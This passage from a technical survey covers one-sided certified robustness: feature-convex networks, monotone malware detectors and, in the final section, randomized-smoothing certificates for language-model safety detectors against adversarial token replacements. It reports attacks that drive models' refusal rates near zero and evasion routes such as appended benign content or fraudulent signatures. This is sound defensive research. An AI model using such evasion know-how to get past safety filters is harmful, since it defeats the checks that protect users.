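To certify a benign input, the defender needs an upper limit on the score, but a tangent plane gives only a lower limit. At the benign point $(0,0)$, the example score is −1 and its gradient is zero, so the tangent plane is flat. This proves that the score is never below −1 but doesn't limit how high it can rise.

Applying the radius formula to benign inputs would give false guarantees. At $(0,0)$ the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite radius, although the boundary is only 1 away. At $(0.9, 0)$ the score is 0.19 below the threshold and the slope is 1.8, so the formula gives a radius of 0.106, although the boundary is only 0.1 away. The formula overestimates the radius because it uses the slope at the input, and the slope increases toward the boundary.

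A limit on curvature would certify both benign and harmful points. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives certified radii for general networks from such limits. In the example, the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of Euclidean distance, so after a move of length $r$ from $(0,0)$ the score is at most $-1 + r^2$. This certifies the benign point up to its true distance of 1 from the decision boundary. Without knowing that the score is convex, the same limit certifies the harmful point at $(2,0)$ only up to 0.65, because the slope could steepen on the way down, which convexity rules out.

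Certifying the benign class with a convex score is sometimes possible, but it can take far more computation. A convex function reaches its maximum over an $\ell_1$ budget at one of the budget's corners, and there are two corners per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so without a feature map it would need 6,144 evaluations. An $\ell_\infty$ budget for the same image has $2^{3{,}072}$ corners.

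A developer can choose which class to protect by reversing the sign of the output, but cannot protect both with one tangent argument. That would require a score that is both convex and concave in the features, and the only such functions are weighted sums of the features plus a constant. Giving the network two convex outputs, one per class, does not solve this, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex or concave.

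### The asymmetric robustness surface

When the defender moves the threshold, the gradient in the radius formula stays the same and only the numerator changes. In the example, lowering $t$ from 0 to −0.5 increases the radius at $(2,0)$ from 0.75 to 0.875. One forward and one backward pass for each harmful test image are therefore enough to compute its radius at every threshold.

Pfrommer and colleagues plot the certified harmful rate as the height of a surface, with the radius on one horizontal axis. At radius zero, the height is the share of unaltered harmful inputs that the filter flags. The other horizontal axis is that share minus the benign pass rate, a difference that depends on the threshold but is easier to interpret than the threshold itself.

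They compare methods on the slice of the surface where the two shares are equal. Comparing whole surfaces is difficult mainly because of randomized smoothing. They apply the threshold to the underlying network, which affects the majority vote only indirectly, so they must classify the noisy copies again for each new threshold. Even to find the balanced threshold, they had to run a binary search, repeating the predictions on the test set until the two shares were within one percentage point of each other.

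On the balanced slice, clean accuracy equals the benign pass rate, so the published accuracies are also benign pass rates. But both these rates and the certified harmful rates differ across methods.

### Four tests and eight methods

The paper uses four two-class tasks. The two relatively easy ones are telling handwritten 3s from 8s and sorting malware files from the Malimg dataset, which represents each byte as a greyscale pixel. The two harder ones are telling shirts from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The classes to certify include 3s and cats.

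The malware task contains no benign software. Pfrommer and colleagues cite licensing problems with distributing clean programs and use one malware family, Allaple.A, as the benign class. The harmful class is an equally large random sample from 24 other families. The benign pass rate of 97.9 per cent is therefore the share of Allaple.A files that the filter passed, and it is weak evidence of how often the filter would block ordinary software.

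The baselines include smoothing with three kinds of noise and splitting noise, a related deterministic method for $\ell_1$ budgets. α,β-CROWN propagates bounds through a network and won verification competitions in 2021 and 2022. Cayley networks have layers designed to keep the Euclidean Lipschitz constant small, and $\ell_\infty$-distance networks have a similar design for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate. The table gives clean accuracy at the balanced threshold.

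| Method | Digits 3 and 8 | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Laplacian smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Uniform smoothing | 99.6% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 67.2% |
| Splitting noise | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% |
| Cayley | 100% | – | 87.5% | 76.1% |
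| $\ell_\infty$-distance | 100% | – | 79.4% | – |

The feature-convex network never has the highest accuracy. On cats and dogs, it blocks about a third of the benign images, while the Cayley network blocks about a quarter. The $\ell_\infty$-distance network did barely better than chance on that task, so the comparison omits it.

### Radii in three norms

The feature-convex network does best under $\ell_1$ budgets. Pfrommer and colleagues report radii similar to or better than every baseline's on all four tasks, and only α,β-CROWN comes close. On malware, the radii are about a hundred times those from smoothing. In a separate test on the four most common suitable malware families, they ranged from roughly 5,000 to 12,000. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 5,000 means an attacker could overwrite any 5,000 of the file's 262,144 bytes without escaping detection.

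Part of that hundredfold lead comes from a limit on the radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify. The limit exists because a finite sample cannot prove that all noisy copies would get the same label. At the noise level in the malware test, with an error rate of 0.001 and results extrapolated to 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 53, even if every sampled copy is classified as harmful. More noise would raise this limit but would probably lower accuracy.

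The tangent formula also suits $\ell_1$ budgets on large images, because for $\ell_1$ it divides the score's margin above the threshold by the largest entry of the gradient. If the margin is 1 and the gradient is spread evenly over 100 pixels, at 0.01 each, the certified radius is 100 for $\ell_1$, 10 for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$. If the gradient were instead concentrated in one pixel, with an entry of 1, the radius would be 1 in all three norms. A larger image lets the network depend less on any one pixel, which increases the $\ell_1$ radius but may leave the $\ell_\infty$ radius unchanged.

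The feature-convex network's results are weaker for the other norms. Under $\ell_2$ budgets, Gaussian smoothing generally gives slightly larger radii. Under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, $\ell_\infty$-distance networks perform clearly better on digits and shirts, although their accuracy on shirts is lower. The feature-convex network is comparable to smoothing and α,β-CROWN there. For the four malware families, its radii were roughly 50 to 90 in $\ell_2$ and 0.14 to 0.24 in $\ell_\infty$.

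None of these distances describes a malware author's options well. Pfrommer and colleagues call the malware result primarily illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions can change thousands of bytes without affecting what the program does. Their certificate does cover changes to existing bytes, whereas earlier one-sided malware detectors protected only against attackers who add content.

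### Milliseconds instead of minutes

The largest measured advantage is in the time needed to certify an input. The table gives the average number of seconds per input.

| Method | Digits 3 and 8 | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 0.00159 | 0.00295 | 0.00180 | 0.00180 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.597 | 994.5 | 0.185 | 0.774 |
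| α,β-CROWN (one radius) | 6.088 | 6.138 | 6.425 | 9.133 |
| Cayley | 0.000505 | – | 0.0451 | 0.0441 |

The feature-convex network is about 3,200 times as fast as Gaussian smoothing on cats and dogs and 38,000 times as fast on malware, because smoothing has to classify many noisy copies of each input. Pfrommer and colleagues classified 10,000 copies per image and extrapolated the radii to 100,000 copies, so smoothing's 5.78 seconds per image on cats and dogs is less than a millisecond per copy. If the timings exclude the extrapolated copies, as seems likely, classifying all 100,000 would take about ten times as long.

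These are certification times, which matter mainly when a developer tests a filter. In operation, the feature-convex filter needs only one forward pass and no gradient, whereas a smoothed filter still has to take a vote over noisy copies of the input. A smoothed filter's verdicts also vary between runs, so an attacker who stays within the certified radius can resubmit the same altered image until the random noise produces a wrong verdict. Resubmitting doesn't help against the feature-convex filter because it is deterministic.

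Fast certificates do not require a one-sided design. The Cayley network's Lipschitz bound covers both classes, and on digits the network was three times as fast as the feature-convex one. On shirts and on cats and dogs it was about 25 times slower, but still took less than a twentieth of a second. Both methods are faster than smoothing because they use a formula instead of sampling.

### Whether one-sidedness produced the gains

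No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of dropping the benign guarantee, because the methods also differ in network size, training loss, noise and proof technique. For example, the smoothing baseline on cats and dogs uses a 40-layer network, while α,β-CROWN is run on a network with one hidden layer of 200 units because its running time grows quickly with network size. Pfrommer and colleagues evaluate the baselines only on the sensitive class but do not train them to favour it.

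Swapping the protected class comes closest to such a test. With the feature map and no gradient penalty, accuracy was 72.6 per cent when cats were the protected class and 72.4 per cent when dogs were. Across all pairs of digits, the median radii were also about the same whichever digit was protected, with a few exceptions such as 1 and 9. These results suggest that a developer can usually choose either class, but they do not show whether protecting one class is easier than protecting both.

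A better control, which the paper does not include, would keep the same features but replace the convex network with a weighted sum, the only kind of score for which the tangent argument certifies both classes. Comparing the two classifiers' benign pass rates at the same certified harmful rate would show how much the convex network gains from being able to curve in one direction.

Comparing the complete surfaces of the feature-convex and Cayley networks would also be informative and should take little computation. The Cayley network's Lipschitz bound does not depend on the threshold, so moving the threshold changes its radii by a subtraction, as with the feature-convex network. On cats and dogs, the Cayley network's balanced accuracy is 8.1 points higher, but whether it would still pass more dogs at an equal certified harmful rate depends on the radius and probably on the norm.

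### What convexity costs

Without a feature map, the inputs the filter passes form a convex set, so if it passes two images, it also passes every weighted average of them. Pfrommer and colleagues call two classes convexly separable if some closed convex set contains every benign example and no harmful one. They prove that a convex ReLU network can classify any finite, convexly separable dataset perfectly.

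It matters which class has to fit inside the convex set. A disc can contain the benign inputs alone if they form a cluster with harmful inputs in a ring around it. If the classes are swapped, any convex set that contains the benign ring may also have to include the harmful cluster in the middle, and in that case no convex score can separate the two.

A feature map can solve this by adding the absolute value of each measurement. Suppose harmful inputs lie near the origin and the score is $1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$. The score is linear in the features $(x_1, x_2, |x_1|, |x_2|)$, so the certificate applies even though the score is not convex in the original measurements. At the origin, the certificate gives a radius of 0.5 in each norm. The true distances to the boundary are 1 in $\ell_1$, 0.71 in $\ell_2$ and 0.5 in $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ certificates are too small because duplicating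 the measurements increases the Lipschitz constant of the feature map to 2 in $\ell_1$ and $\sqrt{2}$ in $\ell_2$.

For cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues applied this map after subtracting the average colour. Without the gradient penalty, the map raised accuracy from 60.2 to 72.6 per cent when the network protected cats. The penalty used in the main comparison lowered accuracy to 68.0 per cent but increased the certified radii. The radii were generally smaller with the map than without it, so its gain in accuracy came with some loss of robustness.

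A convex network can classify every training image correctly, even without a feature map, so the low accuracy does not come from a proven limit on fitting the training data. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each training cat as a weighted average of all 5,000 training dogs, and every attempt left a substantial error. The same was true with the classes reversed. No cat therefore lies in the smallest convex set that contains the dogs, which guarantees that a convex network with 100 per cent training accuracy exists. The network they trained without the map or random alterations to the images reached 73.4 per cent on the training images and 57.3 per cent on the test images. When it protected dogs, the figures were 77.2 and 63.9 per cent.

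They also prove that two sets of random points are almost surely convexly separable if there are at least as many dimensions as points. That theorem does not explain the result for cats and dogs, because the training set has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with only 3,072 values each. With that many images, the paper's bound for smaller dimensions is practically zero. The random points in the theorem also have no real difference between classes, so it shows that convex networks can memorize labels, which does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

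The gap in training accuracy suggests that current training methods fail to find good convex networks. Restricting weights to be non-negative breaks the assumptions behind standard initialization methods, and Pfrommer and colleagues chose small positive starting values by trial and error. They suggest research on better initialization and feature maps. In a December 2023 summary, they posed fitting the cat and dog training images perfectly as an open problem. Even if this were solved, accuracy on new images would still need to be tested.

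Later work on related techniques does not settle the problem. The curvature bounds from 2024 apply to general networks and do not address how to train convex ones. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) tests certificates for an inference procedure on convex networks with about 19,000 parameters, which is a different task from certifying a filter's verdicts. It is unclear whether anyone has since trained a convex network that fits the cats and dogs perfectly.

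## Monotone malware detectors

A malware detector is monotone if adding content to a file never lowers the file's harmful score. An attacker who can only add content therefore cannot get a detected file past such a detector. This certificate covers additions of any size, unlike certificates based on pixel or byte distances, but it does not cover deletions or replacements.

Malware authors often try to evade detectors by adding content to a program, because deleting code may break it. Adding unused code or text usually doesn't change how the program runs. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading PDF malware detectors assumed an attacker who only adds content.

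### A guarantee against any number of additions

Suppose a detector describes each file by $d$ yes-or-no features, such as whether the file imports a particular library function. The feature $x_i$ is 1 if the file has it and 0 if not. Write $x \le x'$ if $x_i \le x'_i$ for every feature. The score $s$ is monotone if

$$x \le x' \;\Longrightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x').$$

Adding features cannot help an attacker evade a monotone detector. Suppose the detector flags a file $x$, so $s(x) \ge t$. Additions can only turn features from 0 to 1, so the modified file $x'$ satisfies $x \le x'$, and monotonicity gives $s(x') \ge s(x) \ge t$.

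Every harmful file that the detector flags has this certificate, so the certified harmful rate equals the ordinary detection rate. The certificate takes no time to compute.

A symmetric certificate is impossible against unlimited additions. Suppose attackers can combine features freely, and a detector certifies both a harmful file $A$ and a benign file $B$. An attacker could add all of $B$'s features to $A$, or all of $A$'s features to $B$. The two results would have the same features, but the detector would have to flag one and pass the other. Against such attackers, a detector can therefore certify harmful files only if it certifies no benign ones.

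### A detector with five features

This example detector uses invented weights. It adds 2.0 to a program's score if it runs at startup, 2.5 if it overwrites many files and 1.0 if it is packed (compressed or encrypted in a way that hides its code). It subtracts 2.0 if the program contains help text and another 2.0 if it has a digital signature from a trusted publisher. It flags programs that score 3 or more.

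To make this detector monotone, the designer has to remove the two negative weights. Anyone can add help text, so the designer sets its weight to zero. A trusted signature is harder to obtain, so the designer can keep it as evidence by reversing the feature. A file then gets 2.0 points if it has no trusted signature, and the threshold rises from 3 to 5 to compensate.

| File | Ordinary score (flag at 3) | Monotone score (flag at 5) |
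|---|---|---|
| Unsigned ransomware that runs at startup and overwrites files | 4.5, flagged | 6.5, flagged |
| The same ransomware with help text added | 2.5, passed | 6.5, flagged |
| Signed backup program with the same behaviour and help text | 0.5, passed | 4.5, passed |
| The same backup program without a signature | 2.5, passed | 6.5, flagged |

The monotone detector stops the attack but also blocks the unsigned backup program. That program has the same features as the altered ransomware, so no detector that uses only these five features can treat them differently. Raising the threshold to 7 would let the backup program through, but the ransomware would pass too unless it was also packed, which would bring its score to 7.5.

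### Enforcing the property in different models

A weighted sum is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Fleshman and colleagues enforce this by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of benign files then affect the threshold learned in training but not the score of an individual file.

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used XGBoost, a library that can make each tree monotone. When a tree splits on a feature, the algorithm sets a limit between the two branches. Outputs for files without the feature must stay at or below the limit, and outputs for files with it must stay at or above it. Later splits inherit these limits. The full model is also monotone because it is a sum of monotone trees.

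A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions are non-decreasing, like ReLU. Constraining only the last layer is not enough, because an earlier unit might subtract benign evidence from malicious evidence, and adding benign content would then lower that unit's output.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested an Android malware network. When they constrained only its output layer, an attacker with full knowledge of the model could still get all of the detected malware past it. No attack worked once they constrained every layer. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which analyses how a program's functions call one another, likewise reports that both parts of its network need non-negative weights.

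### Detection rates in Windows malware

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal had examined between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. To imitate real use, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. They repeated this for five dates and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

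Averaged over the five dates, the ordinary detector caught 74.6 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent, while the monotone detector caught 61.9 per cent at 1.0 per cent. The guarantee therefore lowered detection by nearly 13 percentage points and left the benign pass rate at about 99 per cent.

That loss has two causes, monotonicity and a smaller feature set, and Incer and colleagues did not measure them separately. For the monotone detector, they removed about half of the 200,000 features because an attacker could easily change them in either direction. Training an ordinary detector on the remaining features would have shown how much of the loss came from monotonicity.

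The guarantee does not depend on the age of the training data, but false-positive rates rose sharply when the detectors were not retrained. Detectors trained on data up to March 2013 blocked over 9 per cent of benign programs by February 2014, with or without the monotonicity constraint.

Incer and colleagues also combined the two detectors, flagging a file if either one did. At one test date, the monotone detector alone caught 61.6 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.10 per cent. At the same false-positive rate, a combination caught 72.9 per cent of malware, with the monotone part catching 55.9 per cent. This added 11 points of total detection but reduced certified detection by about 6 points. Since each detector adds its own false positives, both needed stricter thresholds than they would have alone.

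### Non-negative networks and the benign side

Fleshman and colleagues trained two malware detectors on the raw bytes of 2 million Windows files and tested them on 80,000 files. One is MalConv, a neural network, and the other is a weighted sum based on short byte sequences. They also trained a weighted sum on the words in two email collections to detect spam.

Their paper does not report false-positive rates, but its precision and detection rates give an approximate benign pass rate, as in the skin-lesion test. The figures for the unconstrained malware detectors imply that about 49 per cent of the test files were malicious. For the 2007 email collection, the calculation assumes the test set had the same proportion of spam as the whole collection.

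| Detector | Detection rate | Benign pass rate (derived) | Evasion by additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 91% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 88.8% | 91% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 98.7% | 92% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 88.5% | 92% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Spam, 2007 collection, non-negative | 94.0% | 93% | 0% |

The derived rates for the constrained malware detectors could be off by a percentage point or two, because their published accuracies imply slightly different shares of malware. Still, the constraint seems to have lowered malware detection by about 8 to 10 points and changed the benign pass rate very little. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this suits antivirus products, whose makers would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs.

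The spam results show that the loss does not always fall that way. With the constraint, the filter missed more spam and blocked about 7 per cent of legitimate email, up from 0.2 per cent without it. On the 2006 collection, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 15 per cent with the constraint. Fleshman and colleagues did not set the constrained and unconstrained models to the same detection rate, so the false-positive rates are not directly comparable.

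Without the constraint, adding the 41 most benign byte sequences got every malicious file past the byte-sequence detector, and four words were enough to get any spam message past the 2007 filter.

The non-negative MalConv's evasion rate was 0.6 per cent, when it should have been zero. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, and the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware, probably because malware files in the training data were smaller on average. Appending content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the network to give padding no weight. *Mal2GCN* cites other studies that also found the non-negative MalConv vulnerable to appended content, so the guarantee needs checking at every step from the file to the score.

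### Verified detectors for PDF files

PDF files have a tree structure, with branches for pages, metadata and other objects. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) certifies a detector against an attacker who can insert or delete material in a limited number of branches. The pages branch contains 1,195 yes-or-no features, so an attacker who changes only that branch has $2^{1195}$ possible combinations.

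Their network doesn't have to be monotone. They compute bounds on its output for every allowed change and train it against those bounds, much as Wong and Kolter did for images. Unlike a monotone detector, this covers some deletions, but only in the chosen number of branches.

The detector certified an average of 92.27 per cent of 3,416 malicious test files across three kinds of change. The share certified against all three kinds could be lower. Its false-positive rate was 0.56 per cent, compared with under 0.1 per cent for leading unprotected PDF detectors, according to Chen and colleagues. An operator who switched from one of those detectors would block at least five times as many benign files, although more than 99 per cent of benign files would still pass.

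That false-positive rate is low compared with those of some earlier defences. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that trained malware detectors on examples of attacks, without certifying robustness, and had false-positive rates as high as 85 and 67 per cent. They attribute their own lower rate to choosing narrow properties. The narrow guarantee also made broader attacks harder. One automated attack that was not restricted to the certified changes needed up to 21 times as many edits to evade their detector as to evade the baselines.

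These certificates apply to individual files, so a new malicious file may not have one even if the detector flags it. A monotone detector has the property for every input. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) trains classifiers to satisfy several properties for every input, including monotonicity. Training alternates between improving the classifier and repairing violations of these properties. The paper applies this method to detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining, Twitter spam accounts and spam web addresses.

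### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft deployed its first monotone models in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. These models were weighted sums with no weight on clean features. The company later used three monotone models against different kinds of attack, and reported that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that its other models would have missed.

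Microsoft acknowledges that the monotone models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs them alongside each other. The 200,000 devices are good evidence that the monotone models were useful in practice, but Microsoft's account gives no false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many legitimate programs they blocked.

Defender uses another classifier to combine its models' scores. The monotone guarantee may not hold for the combined verdict, because adding clean content to a file can lower the ordinary models' scores, which may lower the combined score. Incer and colleagues avoid this problem by flagging a file whenever the monotone detector does.

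### Newer designs and their cost

Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked for features that lose less information under the monotonicity constraint. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with suitably processed features. One can see this by treating the robust detector's own verdict as a feature. The attacker cannot change that verdict from harmful to benign, so a detector that repeats it is monotone. Monotonicity therefore does not by itself rule out a good robust detector, but the theorem doesn't specify which features to use. The paper's method, ERDALT, learns the feature processing together with the monotone classifier.

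Herzog and colleagues developed MalSets, a malware detector for Android apps. It uses a general text encoder to turn each extracted feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers. A network converts each list into 200 non-negative values, and the detector keeps the highest value in each position across the whole app. The final score is a weighted sum of these maxima with non-negative weights.

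An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. The network that processes individual features can therefore have negative weights without breaking the guarantee, and only the final layer needs the constraint. The text encoder also lets the detector use features that did not occur in the training data, which made up 85 per cent of the distinct features in the test period.

The tests used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, over 30 months.

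| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Standard network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The weighted sum, boosted trees and standard network all used the same 10,000 features with and without the constraint, so this comparison isolates the constraint's effect better than the study by Incer and colleagues. The constraint causes substantial losses. MalSets still loses nearly 10 points, but its constrained version performs about as well as ordinary boosted trees. The strongest attack, which adds pieces of code from benign apps, evaded at least 96 per cent of detections by each ordinary model in the table but none by the monotone models.

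F1 does not determine the benign pass rate. If a tenth of apps are malicious, a detector with an F1 of 38.4 per cent could catch 30 per cent of malware and block about 3 per cent of benign apps, or catch 50 per cent and block about 12 per cent, a difference that would matter a lot to an app store.

MalSets' advantage under attack also depends on whether the operator retrains with attacked apps. When Herzog and colleagues included these apps in the monthly updates, the unconstrained version of MalSets recovered to an F1 of 36.7 per cent, close to the constrained version's 38.4. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3 per cent when the attacker also altered apps enough to keep them from being selected for labelling. Retraining may therefore provide much of the constraint's practical benefit, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

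More detailed features can reduce the conflict between the ransomware and the unsigned backup program in the five-feature example. A monotone detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging any benign app that has all the same features and more. By Herzog and colleagues' count, this problem appears to affect 32 per cent of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3 per cent when it uses every feature.

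### Changes that are not additions

The proof assumes that an attacker can turn features on but not off. Some additions to a file violate this assumption. If a feature records the share of bytes with a certain value, adding bytes with other values lowers that share. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* warns that histograms are typically not monotone for this reason. If a feature records a sequence of system calls, inserting a harmless call in the middle can turn the feature off.

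An attacker can also replace one part of the malware with another. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features to judge which changes would be easy and unlikely to break the malware. They kept all or part of eight categories and adapted some features to fit the assumption.

| Evidence | Easy change for an attacker | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Imported library functions | Add unused ones, or load the same function in a different way | Keep, but merge the ways of loading |
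| Number of files opened | Open more files | Convert to yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32" |
| Packing tool | Switch to another tool | Record only whether the file is packed |
| Trusted signature | Remove it | Reverse the feature, as in the five-feature example |
| Network addresses | Use different ones | Drop |
| Sequences of Windows system calls | Insert calls that do nothing | Drop |

These decisions rest on judgement. Incer and colleagues describe many removals as "not trivial" rather than impossible, and they did not test the detector against attackers who tried to remove features. A malware author can still lower the score by finding a way to do the same job without a suspicious library function.

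Microsoft names several malware families that carried trusted certificates, often because the attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. This contradicts Incer and colleagues' assumption that attackers could not get malware signed by a trusted publisher. In the five-feature example, a fraudulent signature would lower the ransomware's score from 6.5 to 4.5 and get it past the detector. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures, which prevents this attack but also means the models can't use signatures that could help clear legitimate software.

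Packing is a bigger problem for detectors that read the file without running it, because it can hide most of the features at once. Fleshman and colleagues leave it out of their guarantee and suggest running the program and observing its behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the constraint to logs of a running program, so extra log entries cannot lower the score. But malware may detect that it is being observed and behave harmlessly, in which case the suspicious entries never appear.

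Other certificates allow removals up to a limit set by the designer. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomized smoothing that deletes features at random and adds targeted noise, to defend against tools that rewrite malware automatically. Herzog and colleagues point out that smoothing certificates for malware cover only edits of bounded size, whereas monotone detectors withstand any number of additions. They describe attacks that remove malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem for MalSets.

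## Smoothed safety detectors for language models

A monotone detector withstands only additions, but an attacker can also replace words in a harmful prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses randomized smoothing to certify safety detectors against replacements. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if the share of its randomly corrupted copies that look harmful reaches a threshold. The certificate depends almost entirely on this threshold, which is 0.000046 (fewer than five copies in 100,000) instead of the usual one half.

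Attacks alone did not reliably measure the robustness of randomized defences. An attack with full knowledge of each system cut three language models' refusal rates to between 0 and 2 per cent with four deterministic defences, but the models still refused 62 to 88 per cent of the time with three randomized defences. Chen and colleagues don't treat the higher figures as evidence of robustness, because random noise can stop an attack from finding a change that would work. A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

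### From masked copies to a bound

In the masking version, the filter replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $\beta$. A language model fills in the masked tokens, and a detector labels the restored text safe or unsafe. The detector is a general language model instructed to classify the request instead of answering it. The smoothed harmful score $g(x)$ is the probability that the detector labels a randomly masked and restored copy of the prompt $x$ "unsafe".

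Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all $d$ positions, and the masked copy is the same for the original and altered prompts. Every other copy of the original contains at least one token that the attacker removed, so the altered prompt cannot produce it.

For example, take $\beta = 0.1$, two replaced tokens and a million copies of the original. About 10,000 copies hide both positions. If the detector flags 995,000 copies, the certificate has to assume that all 5,000 misses are among those 10,000, and that the detector passes every copy in which one of the attacker's new tokens is visible. Only 5,000 copies in a million are then sure to stay flagged, so the guaranteed score after the attack is 0.5 per cent, down from 99.5 per cent. In general,

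$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Chen and colleagues derive this as a knapsack problem. Each possible copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the altered one. The worst detector must flag copies with a total weight of $g(x)$ while keeping their total value as low as possible, so it flags the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first. With masking, that ratio is 0 for copies that reveal a replaced token and 1 for copies that hide them all. The worst detector therefore flags all of the first group, which has a total weight of $1 - \beta^d$, before any of the second. The same reasoning with Gaussian noise gives the usual image certificate.

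No better bound is possible from the score alone, because a detector that behaves this badly is consistent with everything the defender has measured. The bound is pessimistic for real detectors, though, since few would change their output on every copy that shows a single new token. The bound could be slightly tighter for a detector that only outputs yes or no, because it cannot flag a fraction of a copy, but the general algorithm for that case is too slow for language models.

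The filter can also replace tokens with random other tokens instead of masks. For the same score and a moderate $\beta$, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the difference is slight. At $\beta = 0.25$ and a score of 0.93754, random replacement certifies two tokens and masking certifies one, but for most of the other scores the paper compares, both certify the same number.

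### What the low threshold buys

A flagged prompt is certified against $d$ replacements if the guaranteed score is still at least the threshold $\tau$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d \le \frac{\log(1 - g(x) + \tau)}{\log \beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, even a detector that flags every copy has a guaranteed score of only 0.1 after one replacement, so a majority vote cannot certify even one replaced token. At a threshold of 0.000046, the limit is four tokens, because $0.1^4 = 0.0001$ is above the threshold and $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ is below it.

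The limit is still four replaced tokens when the score is estimated from a sample. If the detector flags all of a million copies, the 99 per cent lower confidence bound on the score is 0.9999954, which guarantees a score of at least about 0.000095 after four replacements. However, a certificate for four tokens is possible only if the detector misses no more than about 37 of the million copies.

Chen and colleagues recalculated their radii at several thresholds for 50 harmful prompts and three detectors. The table also lists the largest radius the formula allows with a million copies.

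| Threshold | Largest possible radius | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 |

These averages also give limits on the certified harmful rate. At a threshold of 0.01, no radius can exceed one, so a mean of 0.89 means that 89 per cent of the prompt and detector pairs have a certificate for one token. The share must be at least as high at a threshold of 0.000046. The mean rises from 1.39 to 1.64 between the last two rows, so at most 25 per cent of the pairs have a certificate for four tokens.

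Every row uses the same detectors and the same noisy copies, so the whole increase comes from moving the threshold. As with the lower vote threshold for images, this change also makes the filter block more benign inputs.

A symmetric certificate does not allow this, because it must cover both benign and harmful prompts. Replacing one token can raise a benign prompt's score by up to $1 - \beta$, or 0.9, so certifying benign prompts would require a threshold above 0.9, while certifying harmful ones requires a threshold of at most 0.1. Certifying both against $d$ replacements requires $\beta^d$ to be greater than one half. The filter would have to mask more than half of the tokens to certify against one replacement, and more than 84 per cent to certify against four.

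Detectors perform poorly with that much masking. For Llama-3-8B, an open language model, the mean one-sided radius at the low threshold fell from 1.82 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.94 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $\beta = 0.9$. Giving up the benign guarantee therefore lets this method certify one or two tokens instead of almost none. This limitation arises because the proof uses only one number about the detector. A proof that used more information might certify both classes.

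### What the threshold does to benign prompts

The threshold comes from a test on benign prompts. Chen and colleagues took questions from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary requests for chat assistants, and had the detector classify 100,000 noisy copies of each. If the detector flags none of them, the 99 per cent upper confidence bound on the true share is

$$1 - 0.01^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.000046.$$

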